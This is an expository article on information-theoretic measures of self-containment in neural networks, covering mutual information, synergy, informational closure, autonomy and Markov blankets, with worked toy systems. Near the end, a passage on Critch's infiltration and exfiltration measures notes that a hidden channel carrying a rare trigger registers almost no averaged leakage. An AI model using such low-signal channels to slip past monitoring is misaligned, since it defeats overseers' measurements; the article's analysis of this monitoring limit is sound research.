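# Measuring how self-contained a neural network's internal representations are

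## What is being measured: a system, its environment and the boundary between them

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. These numbers make up the network's internal state, and they depend partly on one another and partly on things outside them, such as the input and the world behind it. When only one portion of the network is being studied, the other portions also count as outside. Researchers have borrowed or invented various measures of how strong each kind of dependence is. Some come from neuroscience and some from the study of graphs. Others come from theoretical biology, where *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) proposed finding an organism's boundary from measurements over time instead of assuming it. Most of the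 measures use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon published in 1948.

A measure of self-containment would be useful in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does from its internal workings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as decomposing a network and studying the parts in isolation. A researcher can do this if each part depends only on itself and a few known inputs, but if a part depends on everything else in the network, any description of it has to include everything else too.

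### Networks, and how to interfere with them

The basic element of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. It multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights, while activations change with every input. Units are usually arranged in layers, and a layer's activations form a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space can lie along a single axis, and so involve one unit, or it can involve many units.

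In a feed-forward network, signals run one way, from the input through the layers to the output. A recurrent network has loops, so its activations at one moment feed into its activations at the next. The distinction is not entirely sharp, because a recurrent network can be "unrolled" into an equivalent feed-forward network by drawing a new copy of its units for every time step. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) illustrates this with three neurons. The paper classes the ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, as feed-forward, although each word a transformer writes becomes part of the input for the next.

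Statistical relations between activations recorded on ordinary inputs can be a misleading guide to which variables depend on which, because two units that receive the same signal will rise and fall together even if neither sends anything to the other. An intervention instead sets a variable to a chosen value and observes what changes. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a language model that completes "the capital of France is". A researcher takes activations from a run on the same sentence about Italy, inserts them into the run about France, and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, the replaced component carried information that differs between the two prompts. The test does not detect information that the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

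Ablation removes a unit's normal signal and puts another value in its place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes several possible replacements, including zero, the component's average activation over some set of inputs, and its value on a different input (resampling). There is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a given component. The choice of replacement can greatly affect the result. In one test, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the transformer components that its method had identified as responsible for a prediction and replaced the rest. The prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zero and in 3 percent with resampled values. This difference was unrelated to the components under test. Zero did better because it also removed the parts of the network that were working against the prediction.

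### Entropy and shared information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

in bits, and one can read it as the average number of yes/no questions needed to find out the value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that always lands heads has 0, and two independent fair coins have 2 bits between them.

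Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, use a pair of linked coins to show what happens without independence. Each coin on its own is fair. Together they land both heads 40 percent of the time and both tails 40 percent of the time, with 10 percent for each of the two mismatches. The joint entropy is then 2 × 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or 1.722 bits instead of 2. One coin accounts for 1 bit of that, so an observer who has seen it has 0.722 bits of uncertainty left about the other. The remaining 0.278 bits are the mutual information of the coins:

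I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy left in X once Y is known. Mutual information is the same in both directions, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. For a sense of scale, seeing one of these coins lifts the chance of guessing the other from 50 to 80 percent, and that is still little more than a quarter of a bit. The number also leaves out the mechanism. As Timme and Lapish point out, learning that two neurons share 0.05 bits does not settle whether one excites or inhibits the other.

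Conditional mutual information is the information that X and Y share once a third variable Z is known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

Conditioning can lower the information two variables share. If three coins always land alike, any two of them share 1 bit, but they share nothing further once the third is known. Conditioning can also raise it. Suppose two coins are tossed independently, and a third shows heads if at least one of them does and tails otherwise. The first two share 0 bits on their own but 0.19 bits given the third, because if the third shows heads and the first shows tails, the second must be heads.

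Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, explain this double behaviour by splitting up what two sources, X₁ and X₂, reveal about a target Y. Some of the information is redundant (Red), meaning that either source provides it. Some is unique to one source (Unq₁ or Unq₂). The rest is synergy (Syn), available only from both together. So

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Unq₁ + Unq₂ + Syn,

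I(X₁;Y) = Red + Unq₁,

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Unq₂.

Subtracting the last line from the first gives I(X₁;Y|X₂) = Unq₁ + Syn. Conditioning on X₂ therefore removes the redundancy and adds the synergy. *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* (2025) works through a case of pure redundancy and a case of pure synergy. The redundant case is a copied bit, where X₁, X₂ and Y are all the same fair coin. The synergistic case is exclusive-or (XOR), where X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coins and Y records whether they differ.

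| Bits | Copied bit | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| I(X₁;Y) | 1 | 0 |
| I(X₂;Y) | 1 | 0 |
| I(X₁,X₂;Y) | 1 | 1 |
| I(X₁;Y\|X₂) | 0 | 1 |
| Redundancy | 1 | 0 |
| Synergy | 0 | 1 |

Someone who examined the XOR sources one at a time would conclude that neither has anything to do with Y.

Outside such pure cases, there are four unknowns but only three equations. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026), a review of the many proposals, notes that the classical theory lacks the extra definition needed to solve them. Williams and Beer supplied one by defining redundancy as the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about each outcome of Y, averaged over outcomes. Timme and Lapish adopt this definition but also show where it looks wrong. Suppose Y has four equally likely values, written as two binary digits, and X₁ reveals one digit and X₂ the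 other. Intuitively, the sources share no information about Y. But the definition gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, because the sources provide equal amounts of information about every outcome, even though the content differs. The difference between synergy and redundancy avoids this problem because it equals I(X₁;Y|X₂) − I(X₁;Y), which needs no extra definition.

### Three questions in one word

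M is the system's internal state, meaning the variables that count as inside, and E is the environment, meaning everything else. S is the sensors or the current input, through which the environment affects the system. A prime marks the next time step, so M' is the system's next internal state.

Calling a network's internal states self-contained can mean that the whole network is closed off from the world. M is then every activation in the network, and the quantity to measure is how much information the world adds about M' beyond what M already provides (none, in the case of informational closure). It can also mean that one part of the network is closed off from the other parts, in which case M is only the activations of that part and E also includes the rest of the network. Or it can mean that different parts represent different contents, e.g. that some units represent colour and others represent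 shape. Testing this last claim requires a list of contents as well as a division of the network into parts.

The answers can differ. A recurrent network that receives no input and cycles through a fixed pattern is closed off from the world, though each of its units may depend on all the others. Two unconnected networks with a camera each are closed off from one another but open to the world. If the cameras point at the same street and the networks had the same training, they also hold the same contents, so being unconnected has not made them specialise.

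Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found something similar in networks trained on a task. They built two groups of 25 recurrent units, showed each group its own image of a handwritten digit, and varied how many of the possible connections between the groups existed. Each group had to recognise its own digit, but the correct answer also depended on whether the two digits were both odd or both even, so the groups needed to exchange roughly one bit. Even with fewer than one in nine of the possible connections, the groups specialised only weakly in their own digits. Specialisation rose steeply only when almost no connections remained. This is a toy network, as Béna and Goodman acknowledge, but it is enough to show that sparse wiring between parts does not guarantee separate contents. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey,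 lists limited interaction between modules and functional specialisation as distinct properties, and reports no general agreement on what modularity is.

### Choices that come before the measurement

None of these questions can be answered until someone decides what counts as inside the system. Suppose a unit's next state is the XOR of the present states of units A and B, which behave like independent fair coins. The inside provides 0 bits of information about that next state if it contains only A, and the full 1 bit if it contains both A and B. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries with their environment, and the same is true of a network and its parts. Krakauer and colleagues propose trying arbitrary divisions, computing the measures for each, and keeping those that pass a criterion. This helps, but a person still has to choose the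 criterion and the variables to divide. Krakauer and colleagues concede that they don't explain how to identify the best variables.

The choice of units can change the result just as much. Suppose a and b are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal probability. If one neuron's activation is a and another's is b, the neurons share 0 bits of information. If their activations are instead a + b and b − a, the pair contains the same information as before, only rotated by 45 degrees and stretched. But the two neurons now share 1 bit, because one is zero exactly when the other is not.

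Real networks show the effect too. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) examined recurrent networks that had learned 11 cognitive tasks, and scored how selectively ablations could disrupt either task of a pair while sparing the other. In networks with the tanh activation function, which smoothly squashes its input into a fixed range, the score was 0.00 when they ablated sets of neurons. It was 0.37 when they first rotated the activation space and ablated sets of the new axes, and 0.47 when they allowed a more general linear change of axes. Ablating only sets of neurons would have suggested that the two tasks were inseparable.

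Neurons are doubtful units because many respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues find attention heads and whole layers no better. Researchers often instead use directions that a separate program learns from the activations, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) observes that these learned features are not the only way to decompose a network's activity.

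The measurement also depends on the time step. Suppose two units start as independent fair coin flips and swap values at every step. A unit's present state then gives no information about its state one step later, which comes entirely from the other unit, but it fully determines its state two steps later. Krakauer and colleagues expect the regularities they look for to disappear at very short and very long time scales, and Timme and Lapish warn of the bias that comes from assuming an interaction takes 100 milliseconds when it takes 200. In a transformer, it is unclear whether the next step should be the next layer or the next word, and the two choices may give different results.

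Every probability in these formulas also depends on the set of inputs used. For example, one part of a network might register whether an image contains a dog, and another part, unconnected to the first, whether it contains grass. If dogs and grass appear independently, each in half the images, the two parts share 0 bits. If they go together as often as the linked coins do, the same parts share 0.278 bits, although no weight has changed. If every image contained a dog, the figure would be zero again, because a constant cannot share information with anything. Interpretations of activations also vary with the data. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on BERT, an early language model, in which human annotators gave the same directions in activation space very different meanings depending on which dataset the example sentences came from.

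## Informational closure and autonomy

Systems theory defines a closed system as one with no inputs and no outputs. Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2023) note in *A Systems-Theoretical Formalization of Closed Systems* that by this standard, arguably only the whole universe is closed. An engineer who treats anything smaller as closed is choosing to ignore its inputs. Informational closure is a less demanding condition that allows inputs, provided they don't help predict the system's next state once its present state is known. Bertschinger and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006, according to Biehl, Salge and Polani (2014), who apply it to high-level descriptions of a process in *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure*.

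The measures of autonomy have a similar origin. In *Autonomy*, Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost (2008) proposed two measures of how far a system determines its own next state. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues had already outlined them in a working paper. Krakauer and colleagues, including three of the same four people, then combined autonomy and closure in their theory of biological individuals.

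### Two ways to divide the same information

Suppose that the system's next state, M', depends only on its present state M, the present environment E and chance. Everything that anyone could predict about M' is then contained in I(M';M,E), the information that M and E together provide about it. To divide this total between the two sources, one can count everything that M provides and then add whatever E contributes on top:

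I(M';M,E) = I(M';M) + I(M';E|M) = A* + nC.

A* is the system's autonomy before correcting for the environment. The other term, nC, is non-closure, the new information that flows into the system from outside. If nC is zero, the system is informationally closed.

It is equally legitimate to begin with the environment:

I(M';M,E) = I(M';E) + I(M';M|E) = I(M';E) + A.

Here A is a stricter measure of autonomy, because it includes only what M adds for someone who already knows E. Both lines have the same total, so

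A* + nC = A + I(M';E).

The two kinds of autonomy differ in how they treat information that is available from either source. A* credits it to the system, and A credits it to the environment. They also differ over synergy, as one can see from the decomposition by Williams and Beer. With Unq_M for the information unique to the system and Unq_E for the information unique to the environment,

A* = Red + Unq_M,

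A = Syn + Unq_M,

nC = Syn + Unq_E.

Non-trivial informational closure (NTIC) is the difference A* − A, which equals Red − Syn and, by the identity above, I(M';E) − nC. It is therefore large when the environment is informative about the system's next state but adds little to what the system's present state already provides. None of these four measures depends on how one defines redundancy.

Bertschinger and colleagues recommend A when the system cannot influence its environment and there is no synergy between the two. They recommend A* when the system fully controls its environment, because the system then causes any correlation between them. Most systems are somewhere in between, and the observed correlations alone do not determine how much to attribute to the system and how much to the environment. For cases where the causal connections are known, they define a causal version of autonomy.

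### Four one-bit systems

The measures are easiest to understand when applied to systems in which M and E are each a single bit. Consider four examples. In the first, E is a fresh coin toss at every step and the system copies it, so M' = E. The second is an isolated clock, which switches between 0 and 1 at every step regardless of its random environment. In the third, a clock and its environment alternate together, always with the same value. In the last, E is again a fresh coin toss and M' = M XOR E, so the system keeps its state if E is 0 and switches if E is 1.

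Someone who knew a clock's starting state would know its state at every later step, so its entropy would be 0 and so would all the measures. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, avoid this problem by defining each state's probability as the fraction of time the system spends in it over the long run. A clock spends half its time at 0 and half at 1, so its entropy is 1 bit.

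| System | A* | nC | A | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a random environment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Isolated clock | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock in step with an alternating environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M' = M XOR E, with random E | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The copying system's present state records an earlier toss, which doesn't help predict the next one, so all the information about its next state comes from the environment. For the isolated clock, all the information comes from the system itself. The clock in step with its environment can be predicted from either its own state or the environment's, so A* attributes the whole bit to the system and A attributes none of it. With XOR, knowing only M or only E leaves both values of M' equally likely. The whole bit is therefore attributed to whichever variable comes second in the calculation, so both nC and A equal 1.

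### Closure by isolation and closure by prediction

Both clocks are informationally closed, but for different reasons. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, calls closure trivial when the system is independent of its environment, as the isolated clock is. A unit stuck at 0 is also trivially closed and has a zero in every column. A unit whose state is set by an internal coin toss at every step is trivially closed too, even though its next state is unpredictable. An nC of zero is therefore not evidence of organisation inside the system.

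The clock in step with its environment has an NTIC of 1, so its closure is non-trivial. The measure was based on the idea that a cognitive system can reduce the flow of new information from its environment by modelling that environment. *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (Biehl and Kanai, 2020) quotes the 2006 paper's description of NTIC as "an abstract notion of 'modeling'" that does not require identifying an explicit model inside the system.

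However, a system can score well without containing much of a model. If the system that copies its environment keeps its rule M' = E, but the environment alternates instead of following coin tosses, the system's state is always the opposite of the environment's. Each can then be determined from the other, and the four measures become 1, 0, 0 and 1, the same as for the clock in step with its environment, even though every state of the system still comes from outside. Krakauer and colleagues recognise that closure does not require causal independence, only that the system's present state predicts the environment's influence. The later version of their paper nevertheless describes a system with minimal nC as completely insensitive to its environment, which is wrong for this example. Bourrat, in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, objects more generally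 that their measures are associative and not causal.

A worked example in Krakauer and colleagues' 2020 version has the same feature. They simulate a two-state system and vary how strongly its next state depends on its present state, on the environment and on the combination of the two. In one set of runs the environment is random, and in another it keeps its value from one step to the next about 98 percent of the time. When the system depends on the environment so strongly that it copies it, their equations give an A* of 0 and an nC of 1 in the random environment, but an A* of 0.87 and an nC of 0.13 in the more stable one. Krakauer and colleagues describe the information flow as having been internalised, but the system follows the same rule in both cases, and only the environment has become more predictable.

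A low nC measured on a neural network may reflect the regularity of the data. For example, a feed-forward network might label one image per time step. If the images are unrelated photographs in random order, the activations for one will give no information about the activations for the next, and A* will be zero. If they are successive frames of a video, A* will probably be high and nC low, even though the network retains nothing between frames.

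Conversely, a system can learn everything about its environment and remain open. Biehl and Kanai studied a system that keeps a running count of random outcomes, such as heads and tails, which is all an ideal statistical learner needs to estimate a coin's bias. They defined I(M';E) using the whole history of tosses and found that NTIC then equals the entropy of the counts minus the entropy of a single toss. For a fair coin, this is 0 bits after one toss, 0.5 after two and about 3.4 after 100, and it rises without limit. But every new toss still brings in 1 bit, because no model can predict a fair coin, so nC never falls. Albantakis therefore treats NTIC as a complement to closure, not a replacement for it.

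If instead only the latest toss counts as the environment, Biehl and Kanai's formula gives an NTIC of −0.5 bits after two tosses and −0.99 bits after 100. NTIC is negative because the current counts alone reveal almost nothing about the latest toss, but they determine it when combined with the previous counts. The same learner can therefore have a large positive NTIC or a negative one, depending on how much of the past E includes.

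A also depends on how much of the environment's history E includes. Imagine a system of two units in a random environment, where one unit copies the environment's present state and the other copies the first unit's previous value. The system only stores its last two inputs, but A is 1 bit if E includes only the present environment, because the present environment doesn't contain the older input. If E also includes the previous step, A falls to 0. Bertschinger and colleagues condition on the environment's history in their definition, which prevents stored input from counting as autonomy. It is less clear whether memory should be discounted in this way, since an animal that acts on what it remembers does seem more autonomous than one that reacts only to its present surroundings. Albantakis leaves the question open.

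### What a negative NTIC means

In 2014, Krakauer and colleagues wrote that they expected NTIC to be high when a system and its environment enter into complex synergistic relationships. The XOR system is entirely synergistic, yet its NTIC is −1, the lowest possible value for a one-bit system. The remark also conflicts with another passage in the same paper, which names XOR as the standard case in which A* is smaller than A.

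The 2020 version drops the remark. It defines NTIC as redundant information minus synergistic information, as in the table, and interprets it as comparing what a system has already encoded about its environment with what it must obtain through continuing interaction. The biological labels also changed. In the 2014 version, a colony of organisms was supposed to have a high NTIC, but in the 2020 version the measure of colonial individuality is A. The formulas are the same in both versions, so readers of the 2014 version can use its formulas and disregard its interpretation.

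An NTIC of zero is ambiguous because redundancy and synergy may both be absent or may cancel out. Suppose a two-bit system consists of two independent parts, the clock in step with its environment and the XOR system. The values for independent parts add up, so A*, nC and A are each 1. NTIC is then 0, even though the system has a perfectly predictable relation to one part of its environment and an unpredictable relation to another.

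Synergy also makes A difficult to interpret. The XOR system has the highest possible A for one bit, although its present state alone does not help predict its next one. M determines whether the next state will match the environment or be its opposite, but the environment determines in the same way whether the next state will match M. Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that one cannot attribute causation to either side alone in such cases. Ingel and colleagues suggest that Unq_M, the information available only from the system, may be a better measure of autonomy than A. Using Unq_M would remove the synergy, but it would require one of the disputed definitions of redundancy.

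### Autonomy in a trained network

Ingel and colleagues also measured these quantities while training an artificial agent to reproduce the repeating pattern 2, 1, 1. On each pass, the environment either displayed the pattern or hid it, and when it was hidden, the agent could act correctly only by remembering it. The agent's memory was a 32-unit LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over many steps. They tried 11 probabilities of hiding the pattern, from 0 to 1, and trained 30 agents for each. To calculate the measures, they paused training every 100 steps, recorded 600 time steps of behaviour and sorted the memory's values into 15 bins.

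One agent trained with the pattern hidden on 90 percent of passes at first got about two thirds of its actions right, the score for always choosing 1. As it approached a perfect score, its NTIC also rose. Synergy was close to zero, so nearly all of the NTIC was redundancy, meaning that the memory and the environment had come to provide the same information about the memory's next state. One would expect this from an agent that has learned to track a pattern it usually cannot see.

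The environment drives the agent in this task, so A is the appropriate measure of autonomy. The results depend on whether A is reported as a share of I(M';M,E) or in bits. A was the dominant share when the pattern was hidden on more than half of passes, and a small share when it was visible more often. In bits, though, A decreased as the pattern was hidden more often, because the total decreased. One could therefore call the agents that relied on memory either more or less autonomous. Their behaviour supports the interpretation based on shares. When Ingel and colleagues gave trained agents false observations 20 percent of the time, the information unique to the memory predicted success better among agents that had trained with the pattern mostly hidden.

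A second experiment shows how the choice of M can make a rise in NTIC misleading. The agent collected food that appeared in the corners of a grid. It had no memory, so Ingel and colleagues defined its internal state as the set of corners it was heading for. NTIC rose during training, but they do not take this as evidence that the agent had internalised its environment, because a state defined by where the agent is going will match the location of the food as soon as the agent learns to chase it.

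### Searching for a boundary

All these calculations assume a given division between system and environment, whereas Krakauer and colleagues want to discover it. A system's own history can sometimes reveal that the boundary is in the wrong place, even if nobody has measured what is outside. Let M⁻ be the system's previous state. Krakauer and colleagues show that

nC = I(M';M⁻|M) + I(M';E|M⁻,M).

Neither term can be negative, so nC is at least as large as the first. If the previous state helps to predict the next one even when the present state is known, the system is not closed, and some of its information must have passed through the environment and come back. For example, when a pair of units swap values at every step, the first term and nC are both 1 bit for either unit alone. However, a first term of zero does not show that a system is closed. A system that copies fresh coin tosses also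 has an nC of 1 bit, but its first term is zero because its past states do not help to predict its next one.

To improve a boundary, Krakauer and colleagues propose moving variables from the environment into the system and recalculating the measures. If D is the variable that moves and E₂ is what remains outside, non-closure becomes

nC(new) = nC − I(M';D|M) + I(D';E₂|D,M,M').

The term after the minus sign is the flow from D to the old system, which is now internal. The last term accounts for any inputs D has from the environment, which now cross the boundary. Enlarging the system makes it more closed if the flow that becomes internal exceeds the flow that D adds.

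To illustrate the search with the swapping pair, suppose its surroundings contain a clock, a coin tossed at every step, and a unit that copies the result of each toss, none of them connected to the pair.

| Variables inside the boundary | A* | nC | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the swapping units | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both swapping units | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both, and the clock | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both, and the unit that copies the coin | 2 | 1 | 2 |
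| Everything | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Adding the second swapping unit is clearly an improvement. But adding the clock also raises both kinds of autonomy by 1 bit, although the clock is unrelated to the pair. Krakauer and colleagues prove that neither A* nor A can decrease as a system grows. Their 2014 rule of thumb was that an addition is unnecessary if it does not increase autonomy, and by that rule the clock belongs in the system. A search guided by autonomy alone would eventually include every part of the environment that is at all predictable.

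They therefore also consider non-closure (nC), and count an addition as justified if autonomy rises and nC falls. The second swapping unit qualifies. The clock does not, because nC is already zero and cannot fall, and neither does the unit that copies the coin, because it would make the system less closed. Non-closure is a safeguard only when the search proceeds by small steps. If one compares whole boundaries instead, the boundary that includes everything scores best, since a system with nothing outside it has an nC of zero by definition.

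In the 2020 version, Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that precise boundaries would require a penalty on system size, and they do not try to find the best division. In the example, subtracting a penalty of between 1 and 2 bits per variable from A* would select the swapping pair over the other boundaries in the table. A lower penalty would include the clock, and a higher one would exclude the second swapping unit. Krakauer and colleagues give no method for choosing the penalty when a system's boundary is not already obvious.

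When there is synergy, a search that adds one unit at a time can miss a closed group. For example, suppose three units start as independent fair coins. Unit 1's next state is the XOR of units 2 and 3, while unit 2 copies unit 1 and unit 3 copies unit 2. The three units together are closed. Unit 1 alone has a non-closure (nC) of 1 bit, and adding either unit 2 or unit 3 leaves it at 1 bit. A search that required every addition to reduce nC would therefore stop at unit 1. To find the closed group, it would have to try adding units in pairs, and in other cases in threes or larger sets, and a layer of just 100 units has about 10³⁰ possible groups.

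## Markov blankets and leakage across a boundary

Non-closure counts all new information that reaches a system, by any route. This is a strict standard for a system with sensors, such as cameras, which are meant to let information in. It is often enough that everything passing between inside and outside goes through a known set of boundary variables, B, because someone who records B can then study the inside and ignore the rest of the world. When there is a boundary, E refers only to what lies beyond it.

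Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, gave this idea a strict form in 1988 with the Markov blanket. A set of variables B is a Markov blanket for M if

I(M;E|B) = 0,

so that someone who already knows B learns nothing about the inside by examining the outside, or the reverse. Pearl worked with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with a node for each variable, arrows from each variable to those that depend directly on it, and no loops. As Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues explain in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, one can find the smallest blanket by following the arrows. It contains M's parents (the variables with arrows into M), its children (the variables M has arrows to) and the children's other parents. Those co-parents may seem unnecessary, as no arrow joins them to M. But learning the value of a child can make its parents dependent even if they were independent before.

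In an example with 20 variables, Bruineberg and colleagues pick one variable and find that its Markov blanket contains six others. When they pick a neighbouring variable instead, the blanket is different. A blanket therefore can't be used to discover what is inside a system, because someone has to choose the inside before looking for the blanket.

### The blanket as a physical boundary

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave the blanket a much larger role in his free energy principle, which holds that a system that stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were inferring the causes of its sensory input. The argument requires a blanket, which Friston divides into sensory states that carry influence inward and active states that carry it outward. In this stronger reading, the blanket is a real boundary, such as a cell membrane, and a system that loses it ceases to exist.

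In 2013 Friston illustrated this with a simulated soup of particles that exert short-range forces on one another. He drew a graph of which particles affected which others electrochemically, took the eight most densely connected as the inside, and traced their parents, children and co-parents. These particles, the Markov blanket, surrounded the eight much as a membrane would. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, given the short range of the forces, and object that the graph omits the simulation's Newtonian forces without justification. Their main objection is that Friston treats the blanket, a property of the graph, as part of the soup. They propose calling the statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and the physical boundary a "Friston blanket". The second needs further assumptions that the mathematics doesn't supply.

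Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, deny that they have confused a model with the thing modelled. They describe the free energy principle as a map of the part of the territory that itself behaves like a map. They mean only that a system's internal states are coupled to its environment and can therefore serve as statistical estimates of it. They accept that people sometimes mistake features of a model for features of the world, and *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) grants that this "remains possible in principle". This is a fair defence of their use of the word "inference". It gives less support to the boundary, because the argument assumes a system already divided into internal, blanket and external states, and the question was whether a given cell or network has that division.

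Another objection, from Raja and colleagues (2021), is that the principle applies only to systems with blankets, and that some interesting systems have none. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that with enough variables essentially all systems have blankets "in the appropriate sense", although these may be soft blankets that don't completely seal off the inside. It suggests that this may help with things like candle flames, whose boundaries keep changing. But if nearly everything has a blanket, having one does little to set a system apart. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) similarly argue that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all fit the same kind of probabilistic description, which can't identify the ones that produce their own boundaries.

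### Influence through a boundary is not enough

A boundary can carry all the influence between inside and outside and still fail Pearl's condition. Suppose B is a fresh coin toss at every step, and M and E both copy it, so that M' = B and E' = B. M and E are always equal because both hold the previous toss, but B holds a new toss that gives no information about either. So I(M;E|B) is 1 bit, the maximum possible.

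Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, found that failures like this are normal in simple linear systems with random noise and weak coupling, where the inside and outside affect each other only through sensory and active states. Correlations still spread past these states over time because influence travels around the loop of perception and action. Pearl's condition held only for a narrow range of parameters that required a symmetry between perception and action, which the researchers consider very unusual in living things.

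Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, defend Friston's programme but concede that the absence of direct connections does not guarantee a blanket. They show that when the system's long-run distribution is Gaussian, the missing connections do guarantee a blanket if circulating flows do not link the internal, active, sensory and external states to one another. Circulating flows are the part of the dynamics that keeps a system cycling instead of settling down. Heins and Da Costa expect this condition, or something close enough, to be common in large systems with only local interactions, but they leave checking realistic cases to future work. Biehl and colleagues had earlier argued, correctly, in a technical critique that wiring alone does not produce a blanket. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, conceded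 less than Heins and Da Costa later did, writing of the critique's observations that "some are correct and none confound the FEP".

A possible remedy is to condition on the boundary's history. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) states the blanket condition this way, for whole paths of sensory and active states. This works for the coin example because the history includes the previous toss, which determines both M and E. It would fail if a boundary variable took input from both sides. For example, if M and E were independent coins and the next boundary state recorded whether they differed, conditioning on a history that included this record would make them dependent. Separating sensors from outputs avoids this problem, provided that the inside never acts directly on the sensors, the outside never acts directly on the outputs, and the two sides start out independent.

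### Measuring leakage

The left-hand side of Pearl's condition, I(M;E|B), measures in bits how far a boundary falls short. It is useful even after a program has found a boundary in recorded data. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) describes an algorithm by Beck and Ramstead that sorts variables into inside, blanket and outside while fitting a model of how they change. The algorithm fixes the coefficients that would link inside directly to outside at zero, so the fitted model has no direct leak regardless of the data.

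Leakage has to be interpreted alongside the size of the boundary B, since a boundary that includes everything outside the system leaks nothing. A small change to B can also raise or lower leakage, because conditioning on B removes redundancy but adds synergy.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, proposed a pair of measures that follow leakage from one step to the next. The boundary consists of sensors S, which the outside mainly controls, and outputs O, which the inside mainly controls. Critch's terms, with the letters changed to match those used here, are

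Infiltration = Agg I(M',O';E|M,O,S),

Exfiltration = Agg I(S',E';M|O,S,E).

Agg is a rule for combining the values from different time steps, such as their average or maximum. Infiltration is the information the outside adds about the system's next state, beyond what the system and its sensors already provide. Exfiltration is the information the inside adds about the world's next state, beyond what the world and the system's outputs already provide. Both are zero in the example where M and E copy the same coin, if the coin counts as a sensor, because each side's next state depends only on the toss. The single-instant measure gave 1 bit for the same boundary.

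There is a simple relation to non-closure. If M and O together count as the system, and S and E as its environment, then

nC = I(M',O';S|M,O) + I(M',O';E|M,O,S).

The first term is the new information that arrives through the sensors, and the second is infiltration at that step. A robot with a good camera and a sealed case would have a high nC and no infiltration. If a robot instead picked up the same amount of information through radio interference with its circuits, its nC would be the same but would consist entirely of infiltration.

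Low infiltration can also mean that a leak is rarely used. Suppose a hidden channel carries a single trigger signal that occurs independently at each step with a probability of one in a million. Even if the system always responds to the trigger, the channel contributes about 0.00002 bits per step. Taking the maximum over time steps instead of the average doesn't help, because the figure is the same at every step.

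### Self-replicating chemical spots

In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) measured leakage in a system that looks like a good candidate for a Friston blanket. The Gray–Scott model simulates two diffusing chemicals, a substrate and an activator that consumes the substrate to make more of itself. With suitable settings, the activator forms spots that grow, divide, compete for substrate and die.

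For each spot, Pearson took the average activator concentration in the core as the inside and the average in a ring just beyond the edge as the outside. The blanket was the net diffusion (flux) of both chemicals across the edge. Pearson estimated the conditional mutual information from 96,315 observations of spots in one long run, using repeated samples of 8,000. The results are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

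| Known about the boundary | Dependence between inside and outside (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flux of both chemicals | 0.130 |
| Concentration of both chemicals | 0.061 |

Conditioning on flux made the dependence between inside and outside 73 percent stronger. Pearson's explanation is again the co-parent problem. Diffusion across an edge depends on the difference between the concentrations on its two sides, so the flux is a child of both. Once the flux is known, a higher concentration on one side implies a higher one on the other. A linear test had been more favourable, with flux removing about 38 percent of the variance that inside and outside shared. Conditioning on the concentration at the edge, which is not a difference of this kind, reduced the dependence by only about a fifth.

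Pearson next added a band of the surrounding chemicals to the boundary and measured the dependence between the core and a ring beyond the band. With flux alone, the dependence was 0.173 nats, higher than before because Pearson computed the outer ring differently. It fell to 0.032 nats with a band 16 pixels thick and to about zero at 24 pixels, slightly more than a spot's radius. A thick boundary therefore works, but the effect isn't specific to spots. When Pearson repeated the procedure on disks of the same size that contained no spot, a 16-pixel band was already enough. Most of the screening is therefore what one would expect in any medium where chemicals diffuse.

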